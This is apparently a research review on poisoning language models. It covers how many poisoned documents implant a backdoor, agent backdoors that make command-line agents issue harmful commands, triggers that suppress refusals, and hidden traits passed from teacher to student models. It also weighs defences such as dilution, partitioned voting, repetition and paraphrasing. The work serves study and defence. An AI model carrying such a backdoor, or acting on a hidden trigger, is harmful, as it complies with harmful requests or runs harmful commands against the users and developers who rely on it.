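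Almost all the data added in that experiment was harmless instructions, which don't teach the model how to treat a harmful request. Refusals do teach this, but their number increased in step with the number of poisoned examples. The result therefore shows that adding a lot of unrelated clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but the experiment didn't test the effect of a hundredfold increase in refusals.

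The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This model needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but the amount of clean data again made little difference. They then trained it on the switch from English to German, using question-and-answer sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Those counts are 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

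These runs used a batch size of one, so clean examples could not dilute a poisoned example's effect within an update. Most points for the largest set come from a single run, so small differences between the three sizes may be noise.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% at the highest learning rate and 90 examples at a rate sixteen times lower. Llama also tended to need more at lower rates. The learning rate, which developers choose for other reasons, thus changed the required number by a factor of 4.5, while a hundredfold dilution changed it by a factor of less than two.

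The total distance the weights move can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a learning rate sixteen times lower would have required sixteen times as many poisoned examples, or 320, but it required only 90. Using a low learning rate as a defence also slows the learning that the developer wants.

### What the fitted curves imply

Souly and colleagues looked for formulas that describe these results. They used symbolic regression, a computer search through expressions built from a few permitted operations, here addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. They kept the simplest expression that included the quantities of interest and had an average error below one percentage point. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, the search returned

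success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples. With no poison, the outer exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/n, which is practically zero. Each additional poisoned example multiplies the exponent by 0.9. As the exponent approaches zero, the success rate approaches 100%.

Solving for β shows how the required count depends on n. Writing s for the target success rate and taking logarithms twice gives

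β = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/s)] / ln(1/0.9).

In the formula, the number of poisoned examples depends on the size of the training set, n, only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000, 35 at 10,000 and 37 at 100,000.

Those numbers are below the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, probably because the 0.9 in the published formula is rounded to one decimal place. A value of 0.94 would give 54 and 63 for the smallest and largest sets. Whatever the value, a training set 100 times larger requires about 17% more poisoned examples.

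The formula for Llama has a similar shape. The one for Pythia is

success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β),

which doesn't contain n at all. Here β seems to count fully poisoned batches, because β = 4 gives a success rate of 90%, in line with the four batches in the checkpoint test. If so, the absence of n rests on a fourfold range of earlier clean text.

The researchers themselves distrust the exact form of their formulas because many expressions behave alike over the range they tested, a small change in the data can produce a different equation, and the result depends on which operations the search may use. The formulas give further reasons for caution. In the GPT-3.5-turbo formula, n affects the prediction through the success rate without any poison, which the formula puts at 0.2% for the smallest set and 0.002% for the largest. The fit's average error of nearly one percentage point is too large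 to distinguish these rates. The Llama formula, as printed, levels off at 86%, although one of the researchers' Llama models complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present.

A cruder calculation is more dependable. All three training sets crossed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, so a hundredfold increase in n raised the number needed by a factor of at most 1.8. If that number grows as a power of n, the power is at most about 0.13. A fixed share would mean a power of 1, so the experiment rules it out.

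The same data can't distinguish a constant requirement from one that grows like log log n, or even like log n, which increases by a factor of 1.67 over this range. But if the training set grew another millionfold, a requirement that grows like n^0.13 would mean about six times as many poisoned examples, while the fitted formula would mean only about a fifth more.

### Larger models and larger corpora

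In the main pretraining runs, the larger models were also trained on more clean data. Souly and colleagues cite earlier evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples. The extra clean text could therefore have weakened the backdoor while the extra parameters strengthened it, leaving the number of poisoned documents needed about the same.

Developers who add clean data don't usually enlarge the model too, so the relevant runs are those that keep model size fixed. In these runs, the amount of clean text varies fourfold in full pretraining, about fiftyfold in the Pythia runs and a hundredfold in fine-tuning. Adding clean text didn't protect much against the backdoor in any of them. The evidence is thinnest for full pretraining, even though that setting has the most clean data.

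In a later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied only model size. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same 0.1% of poison, so neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share changed. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out command-line tasks. The backdoor made an agent issue a harmful command. With one of two triggers, the attack success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

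Size doesn't always have this effect. Zhang and colleagues, who also held the corpus fixed, found larger models more vulnerable to poisoning that made them repeat their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for the other behaviours. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that success varied unevenly across behaviours and models. A backdoor that suppressed refusals worked 72% to 82% of the time at 8 and 12 billion parameters but was weak at 4 billion and below. One that caused misclassification worked nearly always at 1 and 4 billion but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

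The main runs also stop at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, far below the largest current models, and they test simple behaviours with rare triggers. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety rules.

### Where 250 documents are not enough

Hu and colleagues tested a more complex behaviour, in which a command-line agent issues a harmful command. In additional runs, they trained each model on a corpus proportional to the model's size and used far fewer poisoned documents than the roughly 500,000 (0.1%) in their main experiment. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. Where they tested two triggers, it gives the higher figure.

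| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion, 40 billion | 4 billion, 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked, even with 32 attempts per prompt. This rules out 250 as a general threshold, but a fixed share doesn't explain the results either. In the bottom row, success rises as the share falls from 0.07% to 0.025%, then drops as the share falls to 0.01%.

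Each cell comes from a single training run per trigger, and such runs are noisy. In the main experiment, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed had success rates from 3.8% to 20% with the weaker trigger. The agents also went through clean training after the poisoned pretraining, whereas Souly and colleagues measured their 250-document result straight after pretraining. The harder behaviour and the later training may both have contributed to the failure.

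In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more for another agent backdoor, this time in fine-tuning. The backdoor made the model add a harmful action to the one requested. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model added the harmful action on at least 90% of prompts with the trigger.

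No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when they made up nearly half the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the data, partly because success showed no steady trend when runs were grouped by share.

That last argument is too strong. None of the 18 runs with a share below 15% succeeded, compared with 21 of the 24 above 55%. Apart from one dip in the middle, the proportion of successful runs clearly rises with the share, as expected when runs with more poisoned examples also tend to have higher shares. The stronger evidence is that runs with few poisoned examples failed even at high shares. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, and chance had a large influence near the threshold, where four runs on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean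 examples had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

Clean data did have one strong effect in these experiments, which was to train the models to limit the harmful behaviour to prompts with the trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. For a developer who doesn't know the trigger, this is worse than no effect, because a model that misbehaves on ordinary prompts is easier to catch.

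### The same count can give different results

A backdoor's success rate can vary widely even when the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples are fixed. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three backdoor settings and found success rates from 3% to 80% depending only on which poisoned examples the training set contained. Most experiments draw those examples at random, so their thresholds describe a typical set, and a more effective set may need fewer examples.

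These thresholds also all concern backdoors, and one study suggests that an unconditional trait may respond to dilution differently. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one of two named entities, with no trigger. In their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 3.0 points at 0.001%. Cutting the share a hundredfold reduced the effect about sixfold, with no sharp threshold in between. Like other results stated in percentages, these don't separate the effect of the share from that of the count.

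## How can a fixed number of examples succeed when the bounds depend on the share?

In experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in corpora of very different sizes, yet the error bounds of robust statistics shrink towards zero as clean data is added to a fixed number of bad examples. These results are compatible because the bounds limit average error on clean inputs, while a backdoor acts on inputs that clean data almost never contain. The bounds also describe the best possible learner, while the experiments used ordinary training.

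### The poisoned share among examples with the trigger

Suppose a training set has m poisoned examples, all containing the trigger, and N clean ones, which contain the trigger by chance at a rate r. About Nr clean examples then have the trigger, so among all the examples that have it, the poisoned share is

m/(m + Nr).

This is the local share. In the whole set, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples is m/N. Among examples with the trigger, it is m/(Nr), which is 1/r times as large. If one clean example in a million has the trigger, the ratio is a million times as large. The table gives the local share for 250 poisoned examples.

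| How often clean examples contain the trigger | 10 million clean examples | 1 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One in a billion | almost 100% | 99.6% | 96% |
| One in a million | 96% | 20% | 2.4% |
| One in a thousand | 2.4% | 0.025% | 0.0025% |
| Always | 0.0025% | 0.000025% | 0.0000025% |

In the top row, adding clean data has no effect, so only the number of poisoned examples matters. In the bottom row, the local share equals the overall share. In between, dilution has little effect until the number of clean examples approaches m/r, which is 250 million for a one-in-a-million trigger.

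The corpora in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs were smaller than that. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and at that length the largest corpus would hold about 155 million documents. A trigger that occurs in one of every million clean documents would appear in about 155 of them, so the 250 poisoned documents would make up 62% of all documents with the trigger. In the smallest corpus they would make up 99%. Even if the trigger occasionally appeared in clean text at this rate, most of the documents containing it would have been poisoned in every run.

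The local share also connects the backdoor to the bounds on average error. A model that always follows the backdoor is wrong on the fraction r of clean inputs that happen to contain the trigger. Kearns and Li's worst-case error floor for a malicious share β is β/(1−β), which equals m/N here. The backdoor's error rate is no higher than that floor when r ≤ m/N, or equivalently Nr ≤ m, which means a local share of at least one half. A guarantee about average error therefore can't rule out a perfect backdoor until clean examples with the trigger outnumber the poisoned ones.

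### A proof that the count can be what matters

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proved a version of the top row for classifiers. Suppose a spam filter adds up a weight for each feature of an email, and no clean email has a certain feature. The weight on that feature then has no effect on how the filter classifies clean emails, however many the developer collects, so the poisoned emails alone determine that weight.

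Their theorem covers learners that pick whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the trigger changes only features that clean data never use, the backdoor works with high probability once the number of poisoned examples exceeds a threshold that doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. The smooth theory of pretraining fails in the same situation, when clean data don't constrain some direction in the space of weights.

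Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs on which a classifier can learn arbitrary labels without changing its answers on clean data. They show that some natural problems have zero memorization capacity, which makes a backdoor of this kind impossible. A language model with billions of weights presumably has a large memorization capacity.

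Whether a fixed number of examples succeeds also depends on how the learner uses isolated examples. A method that classifies an input by a majority vote of its 1,000 nearest training examples can outvote 250 poisoned examples even if no clean example has the trigger, because the other 750 votes come from clean examples further away. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) proved that, for a fixed poisoned share, a backdoor disturbs clean inputs less the further its own inputs lie from them. But their bound on the error for inputs with the trigger contains a factor of one over the poisoned share. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, that factor grows in proportion to the data, so the bound eventually gives the attacker no guarantee. They leave open what happens as the share shrinks toward zero, and conjecture that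 the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm.

### Does dilution work against common triggers?

If the effect depends on the local share, dilution should work when clean examples often contain the trigger. It should also work against an unconditional trait if the clean examples show other behaviour on the prompts where the trait appears. Clean text about unrelated subjects should do little in either case, because it adds to N but not to Nr.

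The closest test is on image generators. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) poisoned models so that a request for a dog, for example, produced a picture of a cat. The trigger is an everyday word, and clean training data contain many correct examples of it. In LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million captioned images, "dog" accounts for about 0.1% of the examples.

In an experiment that trained a model from scratch on a million captioned images, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose linearly with the number of clean images related to the target concept (Nr), and averaged about 2% of it. The local-share formula predicts this, since a requirement that grows in proportion to Nr amounts to a fixed local share. Rarer concepts were also easier to poison.

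The poison worked at a share of 2%, so it did not need a majority. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the consistency of the poison images, because clean images of a concept vary widely and partly cancel each other's influence on the weights. Plain mislabelled images were less potent. Each concept had an average of 2,260 related clean images. Human raters judged the attack successful 82% of the time with 500 mislabelled images, about 18% of the concept's total, and 98% of the time with 1,000, about 31%.

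The formula's predictions were much less accurate when the poison came late in training. Shan and colleagues took three models that had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean images, and trained them on 100,000 more images with some poison mixed in. With about 750 mislabelled images, the attack succeeded 85% of the time. That is a local share of less than 0.1% over the model's whole training. But if "dog" is as common in the new images as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 of them show dogs, so the mislabelled images would have outnumbered the clean ones in the later training. Recent examples evidently affect the model more than old ones, but the formula gives them all equal weight.

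The same arithmetic may explain why further training on clean images was slow to remove the attack. After poisoning a model with 500 images, the researchers trained it on another 200,000 random clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. If the target concept appears in 0.1% of images, only 200 of the clean ones would have shown it.

I know of no equally direct test in language models. To run one, a researcher would have to keep the poisoned examples fixed and vary how often the trigger occurs in clean text.

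The closest evidence is the trigger-free preference in Graf and colleagues' models. It faded gradually, as the prediction implies, but the number of examples fell along with their share of the data.

### What the best possible learner could do

A high local share causes failure only in a learner that responds to the trigger. A learner that ignored the 250 poisoned examples would treat a prompt with the trigger like any other prompt, and its clean data would be enough to answer it. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) showed that such learners exist. In the paper's setting, the adversary knows which input the developer will test and may replace a limited number of training examples to make the model fail on it.

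Their simplest defence is to throw away nearly all the data. From a training set of N examples, of which m are poisoned, the learner draws √(N/m) at random and trains only on those. The chance that the draw includes any poison is at most

√(N/m) × m/N = √(m/N).

With 250 poisoned examples among 10 million, the learner keeps a random 200 examples and has at most a 0.5% chance of drawing a poisoned one. Among 10 billion, it keeps about 6,300, and the chance falls to at most 0.016%. The larger sample is less likely to contain a poisoned example whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset, and a fixed number is the easiest case. This argument assumes that the adversary can't predict the random draw. Gao and colleagues proved a similar result for a majority vote of many models against an adversary who can.

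They also proved that this is the limit. If the adversary controls a fixed share of the data, the expected error can approach 100% even for simple linear rules. That is much worse than Kearns and Li's lower bound, because this adversary can choose new poison for each test input, while theirs must corrupt one training set for all inputs.

Ordinary models did not behave like these ideal learners. When Gao and colleagues attacked several standard methods, convolutional neural networks were among the most vulnerable, even though they were among the most accurate on clean data. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways of discouraging a network from memorizing its data, didn't help. Later theoretical work, such as *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), has continued to study what an ideal learner could achieve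 with unlimited computing power.

### The lethal dose conjecture

A developer can't work out from "more slowly than N" how many poisoned examples a particular data set can absorb. The lethal dose conjecture of Wang, Levine and Feizi gives an estimate. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a given input correctly. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The adversary in the conjecture knows the clean distribution and can insert and remove examples.

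Intuitively, once a set of N examples contains N/n poisoned ones, a random draw of n examples will include about one of them. A learner that needs n examples can then no longer expect to draw n clean ones by chance. The limit applies to each input separately, so a model may be easier to corrupt on hard questions than on easy ones.

Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for several simple problems. In one of them, which they call instance memorization, there are Q possible questions, each with one of A possible answers, and knowing the answer to one question reveals nothing about the others. Every training example is a random question with its correct answer. A learner that has seen a question can answer it, and otherwise can only guess. After n examples, the chance that it has missed a particular question is (1−1/Q)ⁿ, so its accuracy on that question is at most

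1 − (1−1/Q)ⁿ(1−1/A).

With 1,000 questions and 10 answers, 90% accuracy takes about 2,200 examples. In general, n has to be of the order of Q.

In a training set of a million examples, each question appears about 1,000 times. If an adversary removes all the examples of one question, the learner can only guess the answer. The lethal dose is therefore N/Q, which is of the same order as N/n. Ten times as much clean data would raise it to 10,000.

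An adversary who can only add examples would need about 1,000 copies of the question with one wrong answer to make right and wrong answers equally common. That is a local share of one half, with r = 1/Q. Here the local-share argument and the conjecture give the same threshold, because the answers to other questions give no information about this one. When answers to some questions help predict others, n can be much smaller than 1/r, and the best learner can tolerate a far higher local share. For a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in clean text, 1/r is infinite, but n may be modest.

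### Deep Partition Aggregation

One defence, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), comes close to the conjectured limit. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed function of each example's content decides which part it goes into, so inserting one poisoned example affects only one part and can corrupt at most one vote.

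Suppose there are 1,000 partitions, and on some prompt 700 classifiers vote for the right answer and 300 for a wrong one. Each corrupted vote switches from the right answer to the wrong one, which cuts the lead of 400 by two. After 200 corrupted votes the count is 500 to 500. The right answer is therefore safe against any 199 poisoned examples, or 200 if ties go in its favour.

The guarantee doesn't cover 250 poisoned examples, but it assumes the worst case, in which each one lands in a different partition that was voting correctly. If they land at random, they hit about 221 different partitions, of which about 155 were voting correctly. Even if all 155 switch to the wrong answer, the right answer still wins by about 545 votes to 455.

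More clean data helps here, provided the developer uses it to make more partitions of the same size. With ten times the data there are 10,000 partitions, the vote becomes 7,000 to 3,000, and the defence tolerates about 2,000 poisoned examples. If the lead is expressed as a fraction of the votes, the tolerance is roughly half the lead times N/n, where n is now the size of a partition. The tolerance grows in proportion to N, as in the lethal dose conjecture.

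The guarantee extends to backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the trigger must not fool classifiers whose training data contain no poison. This is how the defence can work despite a local share of 100%. The trigger may determine the answers of classifiers trained on the few partitions with poisoned examples, but the other partitions don't contain it, so classifiers trained on them have not learned to respond to it.

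The protection this gives depends heavily on the task. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the prediction against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Photographs are harder to classify, so each partition has to be larger and there are fewer votes. Wang, Levine and Feizi later trained the individual classifiers on automatically altered copies of their images. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, and the vote could tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned images. On a set of traffic signs, it could tolerate more than three times as many.

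Language models need far more data than these classifiers. If the corpus that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model were split into 1,000 partitions, each would contain 260 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters, less than a fortieth the size of the smallest model in their study. To train 1,000 models of the original size, a developer would need 260 trillion tokens and 1,000 times the computing power, and would then have to run all 1,000 models on every prompt. Using fewer partitions would not solve the problem, because protecting against any 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 partitions even when the models agree unanimously.

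Partitioning the data would hurt knowledge of rare facts most. A fact that appears on 200 pages would be missing from about 82% of the 1,000 partitions, so most of the models could not vote for it. The method also counts identical answers, which works for labels but not for paragraphs, because two models seldom write the same paragraph. Developers instead train a single model on all the data, which lets it learn effectively from rare examples, including poisoned ones.

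### What remains unexplained

Neither argument accounts for the number 250. If clean text never contains the trigger, the local share is 100% with a single poisoned document, yet Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. Manoj and Blum's theorem includes a threshold, but it grows with the complexity of the class of rules the learner can choose from. For a linear classifier, that complexity is roughly the number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, such a threshold would be far above 250 and would rise with model size, but the required count did not rise with model size in the experiments. The theorem explains why the count need not grow with the amount of clean data, but the count seems to depend on details of training, such as the learning rate and the number of updates that include poisoned documents.

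Clean text without the trigger should also leave a backdoor intact, but the evidence on this is mixed. The slow decline that Souly and colleagues saw under further clean training was irregular. One model lost the behaviour faster than another at first but retained more of it after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three such comparisons and drew no conclusion about the cause. Hu and colleagues put their command-line agents through three stages of clean training after pretraining. In the largest model, the stronger backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Clean updates can erode a backdoor by accident because the same weights handle prompts with and without the trigger, but the local-share formula does not predict when this will happen.

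Hu and colleagues' results also show that a high local share isn't enough. They taught two triggers with the same share of poison, one that never appears in ordinary text and one that can occur naturally. By the local-share argument, the first should work at least as well as the second. But in the largest model, the first worked on only 10.5% of prompts, about a ninth as often as the second. Part of the difference might come from how the test prompts presented the triggers, but presenting the first trigger another way raised its success only to 12.5%.

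A more basic difficulty is deciding which clean examples count as local. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to tell harmful requests with the trigger from those without it, and they mostly kept refusing when a prompt contained something that only resembled the trigger. In the image generators, the effect spread to other concepts. With 100 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the targeted concept, 76% on the concepts closest in meaning, 22% on more distant ones and 5% on unrelated ones. The rate r therefore depends on which prompts a model treats as similar, and a developer can't find that out by searching the training data for a word.

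The formula is even harder to apply to hidden signals, because it assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the prompts on which the trait will appear. Neither the owl teacher's number lists nor clean number lists resemble questions about favourite animals. Whether clean lists can dilute the owl preference depends on how they affect the weights that the teacher's lists change, and the local share doesn't measure that effect.

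## Does the share or the number of teacher examples decide whether a hidden trait passes on?

For a trait that appears on ordinary prompts, the most direct experiment suggests that the share decides whether it passes on. Doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when the number of clean ones doubled too. The number of different teacher examples also matters, because students picked up far less of a trait from 1,000 than from 16,000 when neither set contained clean examples. Most other experiments replace teacher examples with clean ones, which changes the share and the number together, so their effects can't be separated.

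### Twice as much data at the same share

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to favour Catholicism and had it answer everyday requests, such as explaining a term or making a list. They removed answers that referred to Catholicism and mixed the rest with clean answers. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on the mixture and asked it 50 differently worded questions about its favourites.

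A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples. Both were 40% poisoned. Draganov and colleagues conclude that success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their absolute number, whereas the reverse held for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

The poisoned and clean parts grew in proportion, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of adding clean examples or of replacing poisoned examples with clean ones. It suggests that a developer who buys 10,000 examples of the same mixture from a contaminated supplier instead of 5,000 should get about the same trait. Testing whether extra clean examples weaken the trait would require sets with the same number of poisoned examples and different amounts of clean data.

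*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur, Bhongade and Phuong, 2026), a post about the same work, describes a mixture that comes closer to this test. A student trained only on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests named Catholicism more than 50% of the time. A mixture of half such answers and half clean ones had no effect. If the mixture contained 5,000 of each, the number of poisoned answers had not changed, which is strong evidence that adding clean examples dilutes the trait. If it contained 2,500 of each, the number of poisoned answers had also halved, which might explain the result.

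The failure of the half-clean mixture also makes the main result harder to interpret. If 50% clean data eliminated the effect, 60% presumably left little of it, so the sets with 2,000 and 4,000 poisoned examples may have matched because neither passed on much of the trait. That would fit a required count above 4,000 and a required share above 40% equally well. The experiment also covers only one trait, one student model and a twofold range of counts, while the fine-tuning experiments on backdoors varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold.

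### Open-ended requests carry more of the trait

The share and number of teacher examples don't fully determine whether a trait passes on, because some examples transmit it more than others. Draganov and colleagues had a language model score each request by how many different good answers it allows, so a request for a story scores higher than an arithmetic problem. The rate above 50% came from 5,000 answers to the most open-ended requests. With 5,000 answers to requests with middling scores, the rate stayed below 20%, although both sets were entirely poisoned.

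This is probably because a story involves thousands of choices of word and detail, and the teacher's instruction can slightly influence each of them. The instruction has almost nothing to influence in a sum, which has only one right answer.

Answers to tightly constrained requests may still transmit something. When the researchers replaced the clean half of the half-and-half mixture with poisoned answers to such requests, the trait came back. They take this as evidence that constrained answers contain some poison too. A reader of *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggested another explanation that also fits the result. The constrained answers may contribute nothing, and the trait may have returned because the clean answers were no longer there to counteract it.

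A developer who knows only that 10% of a training set came from a particular teacher knows little about the risk that a hidden trait will pass on, because a thousand stories from that teacher could transmit more of the trait than ten thousand arithmetic problems.

### Replacing number lists at a fixed total

Hu and colleagues, who recovered teachers' hidden instructions from number lists, also tested how replacing some of a teacher's lists affects the student's preference for an animal. They started with 10,000 lists from a teacher with the preference and replaced a varying share of them with either random numbers or lists from the same model without the instruction. In both cases, the student's preference grew with the share of the teacher's lists that remained. The exception was the eagle data, where students tended to name "Qwen", the model they were based on, as their favourite animal.

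The researchers' method for recovering the instruction began to identify the animal at about the same share of teacher examples at which the student began to show the preference. In these mixtures, diluting the data enough to hide the trait from the method also made the trait too weak to change the student.

The experiment used the same learning rate for every mixture, the one that gave the strongest transfer from undiluted lists. Tuning the rate for each mixture might have produced more transfer, so the experiment may overstate how well dilution prevents it.

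It also can't separate share from count, because at a share of 30%, a student trains on 3,000 poisoned lists instead of 10,000. Training another student on those 3,000 lists alone would help. If that student's preference were strong, the clean lists must have weakened the trait in the mixture. If it were weak, 3,000 poisoned lists may have been too few.

Clarke and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues (2025) in which a trait almost stopped passing on when 25% of the data came from a teacher without it. Even if the total amount of data stayed fixed, the student still had three quarters of the original poisoned examples. Losing the other quarter seems unlikely to remove nearly the whole trait alone, so the clean examples probably counteracted it.

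### What dilution costs in mathematics

A developer usually wants the student to learn something from the teacher's data, and dilution can remove that too. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested whether a student could learn a teacher's mathematics without its hidden preference. The teacher, Qwen3-30B, was instructed to love owls, wolves or elephants. The student, Llama-3.3-70B, was a larger model from another company and was weaker at mathematics.

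The training set contained 16,000 of the teacher's answers, 60% to everyday chat requests and 40% to problems from mathematical olympiads. The researchers removed answers that mentioned the animal or used related words. They included the chat requests because answers to the olympiad problems alone transmitted little preference, as Draganov and colleagues' results on constrained requests would suggest.

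After one pass through this set, the student named the animal 34% of the time, up from 1%. Its accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 40% to 77%. These figures are averages over the three animals.

The researchers then replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's answers with answers from the original student, which had no instruction about animals. They kept the proportions of chat and mathematics the same. Replacing more answers weakened the preference, but the student also learned less mathematics. The mixtures offered no better trade-off than training on the teacher's answers alone.

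Clean data replaced teacher answers here too, so a set with 20% clean data had 12,800 teacher answers instead of 16,000. The range of dilution is narrow, because even the most diluted set was 80% teacher answers.

The loss in mathematics came from replacing examples of better mathematics with examples of what the student already did. The original student solved only 40% of the problems, so it could learn little from its own solutions.

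Other clean data might do less harm to the student's mathematics. Olympiad solutions by expert mathematicians could teach the subject without the teacher's preference, but Prasanna and colleagues tested only the student's own answers as clean data. A developer could also keep all 16,000 teacher answers and dilute them by adding clean examples. Bringing the teacher's share down to 10% would require 144,000 clean examples, so the student would train on ten times as much data. That much clean data could still move the student's mathematical performance back towards its original level.

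### Repeating fewer examples

Repeating a small sample of the teacher's answers worked much better than replacing some of them. Prasanna and colleagues trained students on random sets of 16,000, 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 answers for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes respectively, so each student's training included 16,000 teacher answers, counting repeats. With 1,000 answers repeated 16 times, the animal preference was 2% instead of 34%, and the student kept its gain in mathematics. The best mathematics score came from four passes through 4,000 answers.

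The five sets differed in the number of distinct examples. All of them were entirely poisoned, so if the share alone decided whether a trait passes on, all five students should have had about the same preference. The total number of presentations was also constant, so it can't explain why their preferences differed.

Prasanna and colleagues suggest that with more repetition, a student memorizes particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern behind them. This fits the course of training, in which the preference kept rising with one, two or four passes but rose and then declined with eight or sixteen.

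A faint pattern might need many distinct examples because chance can hide it in a small sample. Suppose the teacher's instruction slightly raises the average of some feature of its answers. In a sample of n distinct answers, chance also shifts that average, by an amount proportional to 1/√n. This chance shift is four times as large for 1,000 answers as for 16,000, and repeating the 1,000 doesn't reduce it. With too few distinct answers, it can be larger than the increase caused by the instruction.

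A worked solution to a math problem, by contrast, shows the method openly, so a student can learn a good deal from relatively few examples. Poisoned examples in many backdoor experiments also show the unwanted behaviour openly. That may be why fewer than 100 were enough in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, while 1,000 answers with a hidden preference had almost no effect here.

Training repeatedly on the same examples doesn't stop a trait from passing on if the set is large enough. Hu and colleagues trained their students for ten passes on 10,000 lists, and the preference still transferred. The safe number of distinct examples probably also depends on the models. Prasanna and colleagues' teacher and student came from different companies, and a student that shares its teacher's starting weights might need fewer examples to pick up the trait.

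The researchers are unsure whether the result extends to more complex traits, such as misalignment. An animal preference is a simple stand-in for such traits, and part of what transferred may have been a tendency to mention the animal's name rather than a preference for it.

### Paraphrasing

Prasanna and colleagues also had the original student reword the training data. They tried rewording only the requests, the answers one section at a time, and each answer as a whole. The table compares these methods with repetition and replacement.

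| Training data | Animal preference | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 1% | 40% |
| 16,000 teacher answers, one pass | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 teacher answers, 16 passes | 2% | gain preserved |
| Requests reworded | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded by section | 11% | 73% |
| Answers reworded in one go | 5% | 53% |
| 5% to 20% of answers replaced | falls as more are replaced | falls as more are replaced |

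Rewording the requests didn't reduce the mathematical benefit, because the teacher's solutions stayed intact, but it removed only about a third of the preference. Rewording whole answers removed most of the preference, but also most of the mathematical benefit. The student often shortened long solutions when it reworded them, which removed reasoning that made them useful. Rewording one section at a time reduced this problem.

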